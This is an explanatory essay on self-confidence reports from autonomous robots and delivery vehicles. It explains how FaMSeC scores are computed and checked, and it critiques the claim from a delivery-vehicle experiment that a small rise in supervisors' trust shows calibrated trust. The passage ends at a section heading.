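# Machine self-confidence reports: calibrated trust or the effect of assurance labels

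## What do machine self-confidence, assurance and calibrated trust mean?

A machine self-confidence report is a statement in which an autonomous system, such as a delivery robot or a driverless truck, gives its human supervisor an estimate of how well it will do a task. The supervisor decides whether to let the machine act, take over from it or cancel the job. Suppose a supervisor in an office must approve or cancel a robot's run across ground she cannot see. She did not build the robot and does not know how its route planner works. A line above the map on her screen reads, "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

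The wording comes from *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022). In that study, people guiding a simulated robot through a grid of obstacles, debris and craters saw similar lines. Instead of "good", the line could read "very bad", "bad", "fair" or "very good".

If the supervisor approves the run, the robot's confidence report may have brought her trust in line with what the robot can do on that terrain. Or it may simply have reassured her, in which case she might have approved just as readily if the report had used a different confidence word. Designers hope for trust that matches the robot's ability, and the developers of one method interpreted a small rise in trust as a sign of such a match. Judging whether they were right requires distinguishing several terms that everyday speech treats as interchangeable.

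People can often judge what a colleague is capable of after seeing a little of that colleague's work. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) points out that this skill does not carry over to autonomous systems, which succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. A supervisor who has seen a robot cross a car park learns less than she thinks about how it will handle gravel, which is a good reason to want the robot to report its own confidence.

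### Self-confidence and assurances

Machine self-confidence is a machine's own estimate of its ability to achieve an assigned goal, given its uncertainty about the world, itself and its reasoning. The term doesn't imply feelings. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, call it a robot's "self-trust" and compare it with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates a quantity such as a vehicle's position from noisy sensor readings. The filter also estimates how far off that position is likely to be. If an engineer has tuned the filter correctly, this estimate agrees with the real error, and other people can rely on it. Israelsen and Ahmed want a similarly reliable estimate of a robot's ability to complete a whole task, which has to reflect how well the robot's models, data and algorithms fit that task.

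A robot's confidence report also depends on what the supervisor expects. A robot that will almost certainly reach its goal may have little chance of reaching it within ten minutes, so its confidence should be high if the supervisor expects only that it will arrive, and low if the supervisor expects it to arrive within that time. On the scale that Conlon and colleagues used, "fair" means an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations, and "very good" means that the robot should exceed them greatly. The labels therefore reflect both the likelihood of meeting expectations and the margin, so they are not simple probabilities of success.

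Israelsen and colleagues trace the notion of machine self-confidence to *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*, published in 2015 by Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes. A competency boundary is the limit beyond which a system can no longer do a task to the required standard. According to Conlon and colleagues, the work consisted of a model and a display. The model divides the machine's work into sensing, optimisation and verification, and action. The display, called the Trust Annunciator Panel, shows the resulting self-confidence to an operator. Experts had to assign the values in advance for every scenario the system might meet, as Israelsen and Ahmed note, so someone had to foresee each scenario. The earliest machine self-confidence was therefore a human expert's confidence in the machine, which the machine then displayed.

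Other researchers were working on the same problem at the time. AAAI's *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, a set of 2015 symposium papers, covers robots that pick parts out of bins, language understanding, and adaptive flight control. Israelsen and Ahmed describe the early work as ad hoc and tied to niche applications. Their own framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), drops the hand-set values and divides self-confidence into five indicators, which cover the likely outcomes, the planning algorithm's quality, the model's validity, the fit with the user's intentions, and past experience.

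A self-confidence report is one type of what engineers call an algorithmic assurance. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in their survey *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, define an assurance as a property or behaviour of an artificial agent that "can either increase or decrease user trust". In ordinary English an assurance is something comforting, but this definition also includes warnings. A warning light is an assurance, and so is the statement "The green robot has very bad confidence in navigating to the goal", which is meant to make the supervisor trust the robot less.

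The survey is slightly inconsistent about what counts as an assurance. Its abstract includes only components designed expressly to calibrate trust, while its formal definition includes anything about the machine that affects trust. The broader definition is more useful for judging confidence reports because it allows for assurances that are uninformative or misleading.

Israelsen and Ahmed also distinguish soft assurances, which aim to influence a user, from the "hard" assurances of formal verification, which are structured evidence that a system meets its design specifications. A certificate is a hard assurance, and the robot's supervisor will probably never see it. Soft assurances range from integral ones, which change how the machine does its core work, to supplemental ones, which don't affect its performance. A line of text above a map is supplemental because it doesn't change how the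 robot drives, so it can only help through the person who reads it. The line is also what the survey calls a "telling" assurance, which is the same for every user, whereas a "tutoring" assurance adapts to the user's experience and helps her learn over time when to trust.

The survey appeals to delegation to answer the possible objection that a single line is far too little to base trust on, and that a supervisor needs to see how the machine reasons. It argues that people hand work to machines partly to avoid the reasoning, so an account of the machine's inner workings would give that work back to them. A supervisor needs to know only whether a subordinate will get the job done as she intends. This is a fair defence of brevity, but it depends heavily on the line being right.

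### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Other authors define it as a willingness to depend on somebody, or as the act of depending. Lee and See distinguish these definitions using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude. In research on confidence reports, trust means a person's willingness to depend on the machine, and experimenters usually measure it with a questionnaire.

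Reliance is behaviour, such as authorising the run, accepting the advice or leaving the machine in control. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A supervisor may think a robot very likely to succeed and still cancel the run, because a robot stuck in a crater would be worse than a late parcel.

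*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the two failures of reliance their standard names. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give two examples of misuse. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over as it flew an Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. This also applies to confidence reports, because a robot that keeps reporting "bad" before runs that turn out well is raising false alarms about itself.

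Misuse and disuse stem partly from a mismatch between trust and ability. Lee and See, who credit the idea to earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray, use "calibration" to mean the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. On a graph with the machine's ability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and what Lee and See call distrust lies below it. "Undertrust" is a clearer word for the last of these, since "distrust" can also mean active suspicion.

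Another property of trust is resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of ability. A supervisor might rate her trust in a robot at 5 out of 10 on ground where it always fails and 6 on ground where it never fails. Her trust changes in the right direction, and its average may be about right, but she trusts the robot too much on the bad ground and too little on the good.

There is some disagreement about whether to calibrate trust or behaviour. In their survey, Israelsen and Ahmed prefer behaviour because an experimenter can observe it directly, while people rate their own trust inconsistently. They cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust that people reported, but their behaviour did not reflect those ratings. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust, because, as Lee and See warn, it is affected by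 workload, awareness of the situation and the operator's confidence in her own skill. An experiment on confidence reports therefore needs to measure both reported trust and behaviour, and to treat them as separate measures.

The word "calibration" is also confusing because it applies to both a machine's confidence and a user's trust. A machine's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the machine succeeds, while a user's trust is calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. Either can be calibrated without the other, as an invented example shows.

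A robot is assigned 100 deliveries, 50 on paved roads and 50 on gravel. It would succeed on 45 of the paved runs and 15 of the gravel ones. It reports 90% confidence before each paved run and 30% before each gravel run, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its supervisor dislikes robots, ignores the number and cancels every run. Her trust is badly calibrated, and on paved roads alone she loses 45 deliveries that would have succeeded.

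If a faulty self-assessment makes the same robot report 90% before every run, the robot is overconfident, because it still succeeds on only 60 of the 100. A different supervisor has watched it for months and learned to disregard the number. He approves the paved runs and cancels the gravel ones. His trust fits the robot's ability well, even though its reported confidence is miscalibrated.

Calibration alone does not make a report useful. If a robot succeeds on 60 of 100 runs and reports 60% confidence before each one, its reports are calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose among the runs. They lack discrimination, the ability to separate cases that will succeed from those that will fail. Discrimination in a machine's confidence roughly corresponds to resolution in a person's trust.

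### Three responses to a report

When trust changes after a confidence report appears on the screen, three different things may have happened.

A presence effect is a change in trust caused by showing an assurance, whatever its content. For example, passengers feel more at ease in a lift with an inspection certificate on the wall, though few check its date. The certificate could also reduce trust by reminding passengers that lifts can fail.

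Report-following means that a person's trust or reliance changes with the report's content, whether or not the report is accurate. For example, someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast is following the report, even if the forecasts are no more accurate than a coin toss.

Ability tracking means that trust or reliance rises and falls with what the machine can do. For example, a commuter has learned that her bus is on time on weekdays and late on Sundays. She uses that experience to decide when to leave home and is not influenced by the printed timetable, which implies that the bus is equally punctual every day.

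A presence effect is, in principle, fairly easy to tell from the other two responses because it adds about the same amount of trust to good runs and bad ones. This reduces undertrust where the robot would succeed and worsens overtrust where it would fail. Report-following and ability tracking are much harder to tell apart. The table shows the level of trust each response would produce, assuming a presence effect raises trust.

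| Report | Robot's ability on this run | Presence effect alone | Report-following | Ability tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | High | High |
| Low | Low | Raised | Low | Low |
| High | Low | Raised | High | Low |
| Low | High | Raised | Low | High |

If the robot's reports are accurate, only the top two rows occur, and in those rows the last two columns are identical. The robot in the earlier example correctly reported 90% on paved roads and 30% on gravel. A novice supervisor who knows nothing about roads and approves whenever the number is high will make the same 100 decisions as a veteran who knows where the robot gets stuck. The novice's trust correlates with the robot's ability because she copies a report that does. We couldn't tell from their choices, however many we recorded, which of them understood the robot.

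To separate the two, an experimenter has to break the link between the machine's ability and its report, for instance by making some reports wrong, and then measure which way trust changes. The bottom two rows of the table show the relevant cases. Real people may well trust the machine a little more when it gives any report, respond strongly to the report's content, and partly correct their trust based on what they have seen the machine do.

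It still makes sense for the supervisor to follow the robot's report. She has little else to go on in the office, and if the report is accurate, following it calibrates her trust to the robot's competence. But her trust stays calibrated only as long as the report stays accurate. Mud on a sensor, for example, may ruin the robot's navigation without affecting its self-assessment. The report will still read "good", and she will send the robot out. She would also have trouble noticing the error because, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge, it is generally difficult to tell whether an assessment of a machine's competence is correct.

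## How does a machine compute its self-confidence?

A robot usually assesses its confidence before it sets out. Its software simulates the job many times using the robot's own model of the world, converts the results into a score, and converts the score into a word such as "good". Because the assessment comes before the job, the robot can keep reporting "good" confidence when its sensor is muddy. Israelsen and colleagues give the fullest account of the calculation, using the example of a driverless truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A human dispatcher decides whether to let the truck go.

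### The planning problem and the five indicators

The truck's software treats the delivery as a Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The process has four parts. The states are the possible combinations of the truck's and the gang's positions. The actions are the moves the truck can make, such as turning left, going back or staying put. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward model assigns a number to each step. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the truck got there.

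A solver is an algorithm that uses this description to find a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count slightly less than earlier ones.

Each FaMSeC indicator covers something that could go wrong between the user's request and the finished job.

| Indicator | Question | Progress |
|---|---|---|
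| Intent alignment | Did the machine turn the user's wishes into the right task? | Proposals only |
| Model validity | Does the machine's model predict what really happens? | A check that runs during the task |
| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough, given the model? | Implemented |
| Outcome assessment | How favourable are the likely results of following the policy? | Implemented |
| Past experience | What do earlier runs by this machine or similar ones suggest? | Proposals only |

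This was the state of the work in the 2025 version of Israelsen and colleagues' article. Outcome assessment and solver quality came first because they assume the model is correct, so the machine can already calculate them. The other indicators require evidence from outside the model. To assess intent alignment fully, the machine would have to check whether its states and rewards can represent everything the user cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that does this. A statistical test of model validity needs records of real runs, so the truck can't perform one before its first delivery on a new road network. The check that runs during the task comes from *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024). A score combining all five indicators is still mostly an idea.

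### From simulated runs to a label

Outcome assessment starts once the solver has produced a policy. The software repeatedly simulates the delivery under that policy, drawing the gang's moves and other chance events from the transition model, and records the total reward of each run. In one example, Israelsen and colleagues simulated the same delivery 10,000 times. The results formed a cluster of safe arrivals and a slightly larger cluster of captures.

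Someone then has to set a minimum acceptable outcome. For the truck, a threshold of zero points means reaching the destination within ten steps without being caught, because each step subtracts 100 points and ten steps cancel the reward for arriving.

The software next measures how far the runs ended from the threshold. For each possible result above it, the software multiplies the distance by the probability of that result, and it adds up the products. The total is the upper partial moment, *U*. The same sum for results below the threshold is the lower partial moment, *L*. A narrow miss adds little to *L*, while a disaster adds a lot. The ratio of *U* to *L* can be anything from zero to infinity, so Israelsen and colleagues squash it into a range from −1 to +1:

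$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-k\log(U/L)}}-1 = \frac{U^k-L^k}{U^k+L^k}$$

The constant *k* sets how steeply the score changes when *U* and *L* are nearly equal. With *k* = 1, the score is the difference between the two margins divided by their sum. It is +1 if every run beats the threshold, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the margins are equal.

Suppose a robot simulates 100 runs with a threshold of 0. It earns 80 points in each of 80 runs and loses 110 in each of the other 20. The upper margin is 0.8 × 80 = 64 and the lower margin is 0.2 × 110 = 22. The score is (64 − 22) / (64 + 22) = 42/86, or about 0.49.

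The average reward, which the solver maximises, would be less informative. In this example the average is 42 points, and a robot that earned exactly 42 points on every run would have the same average but a score of +1. Israelsen and colleagues borrowed partial moments from finance, where analysts use them to rate investments, because an average doesn't show the spread of results or the worst cases. The approach also suits people's tendency to judge uncertain results as gains or losses from a reference point.

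The last step is to turn the score into a word. In 2024, Conlon and colleagues published cut-points for a scale from 0 to 1. The table also converts them to the −1 to +1 scale and to the ratio of the two margins.

| Label | Score, 0 to 1 | Score, −1 to +1 | *U* divided by *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Below 0.25 | Below −0.5 | Below 1/3 |
| Bad | 0.25 to 0.4 | −0.5 to −0.2 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Fair | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 2/3 to 1.5 |
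| Good | 0.6 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Very good | 0.75 and above | 0.5 and above | 3 and above |

The example robot scores 0.74 on the 0 to 1 scale, just short of "very good", so its supervisor would read "good". Chance can easily change the label when a score is this close to a boundary. Conlon and colleagues used only ten simulated runs per assessment in their experiments because each run was slow. If the example robot had simulated ten runs and failed in one instead of two, its label would have been "very good".

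The formula that Conlon and colleagues print applies the squashing function directly to the ratio of *U* to *L*, without taking its logarithm. The ratio is never negative, so the result can't fall below 0.5. With the formula as printed, a robot that failed in every simulation would report "fair" confidence, and no robot could ever report "bad". The missing logarithm is almost certainly a mistake in the write-up, because Conlon and colleagues say the statistic ranges from negative to positive infinity, which is true of the logarithm of the ratio but not of the ratio itself. In their experiments, a robot's confidence also drops to nearly zero when it finds a wall across its path.

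### Why the score is not a probability of success

The example robot succeeds in 80% of its simulations, but its score is 0.49 on one scale and 0.74 on the other. The score differs from the success rate because it also depends on the size of the gains and losses. If the robot lost 1,000 points in each of the 20 failures instead of 110, it would still succeed 80% of the time, but its label would fall to "very bad". Conversely, in an example by Israelsen and colleagues, a run is equally likely to end 25 points above the threshold or 5 points below it. The score is about 0.67, so by the cut-points above the robot would report "very good" confidence in a task that it fails half the time.

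This weighting is deliberate and often sensible, since a dispatcher should care whether failure means a dented bumper or a lost truck. But a reader could easily take "very good" to mean "almost certain to work". The 2022 robot study defines "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, and even this definition fits the formula only when gains and losses are about the same size.

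The score also discards information that a supervisor might want. A robot that is equally likely to gain or lose 10 points scores the same as one equally likely to gain or lose 1,000. If every run beats the threshold, the score is +1, whether the margin is one point or a thousand. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately positive score may describe a robot that will probably do slightly better than required but has a remote chance of a large loss. It may equally describe one that will probably fall slightly short but has a small chance of a very large gain. The one-word label leaves out even more, including the threshold.

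A simpler variant, the Omega ratio, leaves out the margins and divides the probability of success by the probability of failure. For the example robot the ratio is 4, which converts to 0.8 on the 0 to 1 scale, the same as the simulated success rate. Israelsen and colleagues consider it well suited to tasks that either succeed or fail. They prefer the margins for other tasks because a count of successes doesn't show how far short the machine might fall.

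### Solver quality

A poor outcome score doesn't show what caused it. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, the truck's road network had plenty of escape routes, but the solver had stopped before it found a good policy. Every simulated run ended below zero, so the score was −1. That was a fair forecast for a truck following that policy, but a dispatcher could easily have blamed the roads instead of the solver.

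Solver quality helps to distinguish a hard task from bad planning. Exact solvers examine every state and action, which takes too long in large problems, so the truck uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures to a limited depth. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) assesses this kind of approximate solver by comparing the rewards it earns in simulation with those of a trusted solver. The trusted solver can use more time and computing power than the truck has, so a statistical model, trained in advance, predicts what the trusted solver would earn on a new road network. The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the truck's solver does as well as the trusted one.

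Israelsen and colleagues later tried this on two road networks. On the smaller one, with 13 junctions, solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead did about equally well. On the larger one, with 45 junctions, solvers that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than a trusted solver that looked 25 steps ahead. The same planning software can therefore work well on a small network but badly on a larger one, and the score reflects this.

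The 2018 paper relates the two indicators by comparing the machine to an athlete. A skilled athlete may know that her team is too far behind to win, which corresponds to high solver quality and a poor expected outcome. A weak and naive athlete may expect to win, but her forecast is unreliable. Likewise, an outcome score is trustworthy only if the solver is good. How much a high solver-quality score means depends on the trusted solver used for comparison. The paper allows that solver to be anything from optimal to "abysmal", so a solver could score 1 by matching a poor one.

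### Checking confidence against results

To find out whether a machine's confidence is right, someone has to compare its predictions with what happens. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. For example:

- A robot predicts 90% and succeeds, which gives (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
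- It predicts 90% again and fails, which gives (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so its Brier score over the two runs is 0.41.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The robot in the earlier example would succeed on 45 of 50 paved runs and 15 of 50 gravel runs. If it predicts 90% on paved roads and 30% on gravel, its Brier score is 0.15. If it predicts its overall success rate of 60% every time, it stays calibrated but loses all discrimination, and its score worsens to 0.24. If it predicts 90% every time, its score is 0.33. The Brier score does not measure competence, because a robot that fails every time and always predicts failure gets a perfect score.

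The method requires a probability, so it works well with the Omega ratio, but it works with the margin-weighted score only when success and failure lie equally far from the threshold. The robot that succeeds 80% of the time but loses 1,000 points when it fails has a score of 0.24 on the 0 to 1 scale. Treating that score as a probability would give a Brier score of 0.47, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 80%. The robot would look badly calibrated even though its simulations were exactly right.

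### When the model is wrong

Engineers can calculate Brier scores from real or simulated runs, but simulated runs prove little if they come from the same model as the predictions. Israelsen and colleagues admit that the data behind their indicators come largely from the machine's own version of the task and "may be untrustworthy to start with". They compare the danger to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to judge their own work.

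In one example, a rise in fuel prices leads the gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush at spots that are hard to escape. If the transition model contains no ambushes, the simulated truck gets through and its confidence stays high. A trusted solver wouldn't expose the error, because it would plan with the same faulty model.

The algorithm that Conlon and colleagues developed in 2024 can detect some of these errors once the robot is moving. Before the run, the robot simulates the task, reports its confidence and stores the positions it expects to reach at each moment. During the run, it compares its measured position with the stored prediction once a second by computing a "surprise index", which is the total probability of all positions less likely than the measured one. The index is close to 1 for an ordinary position and close to 0 for a very surprising one. If the index drops below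 a threshold the designer chose, the robot simulates the rest of the task again and updates its report.

In simulated trials, the check's index dropped sharply when the robot met something its model had left out. The index averaged 0.88 when the model included a patch of ground that slowed the robot down, 0.16 when the model left out the patch, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the way. Each check took 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds, which is why the robot doesn't reassess itself all the time. The robot had 60 seconds to finish its drive, not counting time spent on reassessment.

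A higher threshold triggered more reassessments and made the robot's confidence more accurate. But Conlon and colleagues measured accuracy against repeated reassessments in the same simulator, so their result shows that the shortcut can match constant reassessment, not that either method predicts real success. The robot also had a sensor that could detect the slow patch and the wall, and it added both to its model. Without that sensor, it might have noticed that something was wrong, but its new simulations would still have left out the cause.

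A machine can also detect only the kinds of trouble its designers told it to look for. The robot in these experiments monitored its three position coordinates, so it would not detect an overheating motor until the problem altered its movement. Conlon and colleagues advise designers to monitor whatever they expect a change in competence to affect. Israelsen and colleagues concede that designers can't know for certain which of their assumptions will matter, or list every way those assumptions might fail.

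## What did the delivery-vehicle experiment find?

Even an accurate confidence score may not help the person who reads it. Brett Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado Boulder, *Algorithmic Assurances and Self-Assessment of Competency Boundaries in Autonomous Systems*, describes an experiment that tested whether FaMSeC reports help people. Participants played the dispatcher in the doughnut-delivery problem and decided whether to send the truck out. Israelsen and colleagues later interpreted the results as a sign that participants' trust in the truck matched its ability.

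Their article describes the experiment in a paragraph, and Israelsen and Ahmed summarise it more briefly. The article cites *Machine Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-Analysis of Decision Processes* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) for the experiment, but that paper's abstract mentions only numerical tests of the solver-quality score.

### The task and the payment rule

Israelsen recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant made 40 decisions about randomly assigned deliveries. For each decision, they saw a road map showing the destination and where the truck and the motorcycle gang started, and then either authorised the delivery or cancelled it. They couldn't suggest another route.

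The experiment compared four conditions:

- Some participants saw an outcome report, which rated how favourable the likely results of the run were.
- Some saw a solver-quality report, which rated the truck's planning software against a trusted solver.
- Some saw both reports.
- The control group saw neither, although the truck and its software were the same.

The reports used ratings on an ordered scale, like those in a questionnaire, instead of the raw scores. Each participant stayed in one condition (a between-subjects design), so nobody could compare the truck with and without its reports. Any effect of the reports therefore has to appear as a difference between groups.

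The outcome report bears directly on whether to approve or cancel. The solver-quality report is harder to use alone because it mainly shows how much to trust the outcome report.

Participants earned money for approved runs in which the truck reached its destination without being caught. They paid a heavy penalty if they approved a run that ended in capture and a light penalty if they cancelled. The heavy penalty discourages people from approving everything, and the light one discourages them from cancelling everything. If *g* is the payment for a successful run, *c* the penalty for a capture, *k* the penalty for cancelling and *p* the probability of success, a participant who wants to earn as much as possible should approve when

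$$p > \frac{c-k}{g+c}$$

Israelsen and colleagues don't give the amounts, but invented ones show how the rule works. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a capture loses 3 and a cancellation loses 0.2. A participant should then approve any delivery with more than a 70% chance of success. Suppose also that 20 of the 40 deliveries have a 90% chance of success, the other 20 have a 20% chance, and every failure is a capture. The table gives the average results of three strategies.

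| Strategy | Delivered | Captured | Cancelled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 22 | 18 | 0 | −32 |
| Cancel everything | 0 | 0 | 40 | −8 |
| Approve only the 20 easier runs | 18 | 2 | 20 | 8 |

A good report would let participants tell the easier runs from the harder ones, and participants who can do this do much better than those who can't. A participant who approves every run completes the most deliveries but has the worst score, so the number of completed deliveries is a poor measure of judgement unless captures are counted too.

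### The maps and the accuracy of the reports

The experiment used data from road networks that Israelsen and colleagues had generated at random. They began with 500 networks of 8 to 35 junctions, each with a random value for the truck's reliability, meaning the probability that it would go to the chosen junction rather than a different neighbouring one. They discarded 159 networks and kept 341. Some of the discarded networks had so many roads that people would have struggled to read the map. In others, the truck started right next to its destination or to the gang.

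Deliveries that start next to the destination or the gang are the easiest to judge from the map alone. Without them, the control group had fewer obvious decisions to get right, so the reports could make a bigger difference. A dispatcher who handles many obvious cases would probably gain less from the same reports.

To see whether the scores were informative, Israelsen and colleagues plotted both scores for every network alongside the result of one simulated delivery. Successes were more common where both scores were high. The check was partly fair because they settled on the formulas before making the plot, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit it. But the results came from the same simulated world as the scores, so the plot is weak evidence about a real truck. Chance also had a large effect on the results. Some trucks with low scores succeeded by luck, and in one example a truck failed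 through bad luck, though its prospects were better than its result suggested.

The reports may have given participants information they couldn't get from the maps. In the simulations, the truck generally earned more when it was more reliable, while the number of junctions had only a weak effect. Israelsen and colleagues write that the maps showed different destinations and starting points, but they don't say whether the maps showed the truck's reliability. If the maps left it out, two deliveries with very different chances of success could have looked identical on the screen, and participants could have told them apart only by the reports.

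Even the solver-quality report may have reflected the difficulty of the map. The statistical model that predicted the trusted solver's reward used only the number of junctions and the truck's reliability, not where the gang started. If the experiment used this model, an awkward starting position could have lowered the truck's solver-quality score even when its software had planned as well as possible. Participants who saw only that report may therefore have had a rough guide to the delivery's prospects, although its name suggested that it measured the quality of the solver.

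### What the experiment found

Israelsen measured performance by total delivery score and participants' decision time, and trust by follow-up surveys. The two published summaries report the results somewhat differently.

| Measure | Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022 | Israelsen and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Seeing either or both reports had a strong positive effect on the total score | The group that saw both reports did significantly better than the other groups and completed more deliveries on average |
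| Trust | A weaker positive effect | Slightly higher in the group that saw both reports than in the other groups |
| Decision time | A negligible effect | Not mentioned |

The summaries are compatible if one report helped and two helped more, but they support different conclusions for designers. Under the 2022 wording, a single report may be worth having. The 2025 wording supports only the combination of two reports, and it leaves open whether people who saw one report did better than people who saw none.

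They also describe performance differently. As the invented example showed, a group could complete more deliveries by approving more runs, even if many of those runs ended in capture. The 2022 result is stronger evidence of good decisions because it concerns the total score. Together, the summaries suggest that people who saw both reports completed more deliveries without losing the gain to penalties. It is also mildly encouraging that they did so without taking noticeably longer over each decision.

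The trust result is much harder to assess. Neither summary gives the group sizes, average scores, statistical tests, numerical effect sizes or trust survey questions. Israelsen and colleagues call the difference in performance significant, which normally means that a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. They don't use that word for the increase in trust, which they describe as slight, with a small effect size.

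An effect size expresses a difference between groups on a standard scale. The most common version, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, researchers call a *d* of about 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Israelsen and colleagues don't state which effect size measure they used or what value they found.

If Israelsen divided the 255 participants evenly among the four conditions, each group had about 64 people. For two groups of that size, an estimated *d* of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.55, so the true effect on trust could be slightly negative, zero or medium. Comparing the group that saw both reports with everyone else combined would narrow the interval only to about −0.08 to 0.48. These are rough figures, and the real intervals may be narrower or wider depending on the group sizes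 and the analysis. Still, an experiment of this size is much better at detecting a strong effect on performance than at measuring a small effect on trust.

### How the developers interpreted the rise in trust

Israelsen and colleagues considered it good news that the increase was small. They said it indicated "reasonable calibration of supervisor expectations in relation to actual robot abilities", as opposed to "superficial increases in trust due to the mere presence of algorithmic assurances", which the first section called a presence effect. They added that two later experiments with robots had similar findings, including one that compared FaMSeC reports with random ones.

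Their interpretation takes up a single sentence, so some of the reasoning is implicit. Set out in full, the argument seems to be:

1. The delivery task was difficult, so the truck's ability to complete it was limited. (The difficulty is stated; the limit on the truck's ability is implied.)
2. The truck's observed performance shows what it could actually do. (Implied.)
3. Supervisors who saw both reports trusted the truck more than the other groups did, but only slightly. (Stated.)
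4. If the reports had brought supervisors' expectations into line with the truck's limited ability, trust would have risen only slightly. (Implied.)
5. If supervisors had been responding merely to the presence of reports, trust would have risen by more than that. (Implied.)

The small rise indicates that supervisors' expectations were reasonably well calibrated to the truck's ability, not that the reports had superficially reassured them.

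Israelsen and colleagues base their interpretation on the size of the trust effect, not on the better performance of the group that saw both reports. A reader may take the performance result as support for the same conclusion because they report it just before the trust result.

Their phrase "based on observed agent performance" can also mean two things. The supervisors may have watched the truck succeed and fail over 40 deliveries and adjusted their expectations accordingly, in which case their own experience of the truck could account for some of the calibration. Or the researchers may have observed the truck's performance and judged the supervisors' expectations against it, in which case we can't tell from the phrase what the supervisors learned.

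The experiment varied which reports people saw, but not whether the reports were true. Every rating came from the software's own assessment of the particular truck and delivery, and no group saw random ratings, deliberately false ones or a reassuring message with no information in it. Participants who saw both reports therefore differed from the control group in two ways, since they had something extra on their screens and it was informative.

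Some approved runs presumably failed after favourable reports. Those failures didn't make the reports false, because a truck that is likely to succeed still fails occasionally.

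## Does a small rise in trust show that trust is calibrated?

A small rise in trust is equally consistent with calibrated trust and with a mild effect of the report's mere presence, and an average trust score isn't enough to distinguish them. Israelsen and colleagues had to infer calibration from the size of the rise because no group in the delivery experiment saw an empty or false report.

### The case for the developers' interpretation

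Their inference is somewhat persuasive. On a difficult task, a well-informed supervisor would trust the truck more on promising deliveries and less on the others, so her overall trust would not rise much. A large rise would have suggested that the reports were making people trust the truck well beyond its ability, so the small rise makes such overtrust less likely.

But what calibration predicts depends on how much people trusted the truck to begin with. Put trust and ability on the same scale from 0 to 1. If reports make trust match ability on every run, average trust ends up equal to average ability, so

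$$\text{change in average trust} = \text{average ability} - \text{average trust without reports}$$

Calibration predicts a small rise in trust only when average trust starts slightly below average ability. If a robot succeeds on 95% of its runs and its supervisors' trust without reports is 0.50, calibration requires their trust to rise by 0.45. A rise of 0.05 would leave the robot badly undertrusted. If the robot succeeded on only 20% of its runs, calibration would require trust to fall by 0.30, so even a small rise would move trust in the wrong direction.

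Neither published summary of the delivery experiment gives the control group's trust or compares it with the truck's success rate. The difficulty of the task doesn't show whether that trust was too high or too low, and it may even be evidence against the developers' interpretation. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications and found that people can usually tell reliable systems from unreliable ones without help. In some of the studies, though, people trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little. If the dispatchers also overtrusted a truck that often failed, good reports should have lowered their trust.

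Wischnewski and colleagues left out of their survey studies that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation. They reasoned that nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing what the system can do. The published trust result from the delivery experiment has the same limitation, since it only compares trust with and without self-confidence reports.

### Other causes of a small rise

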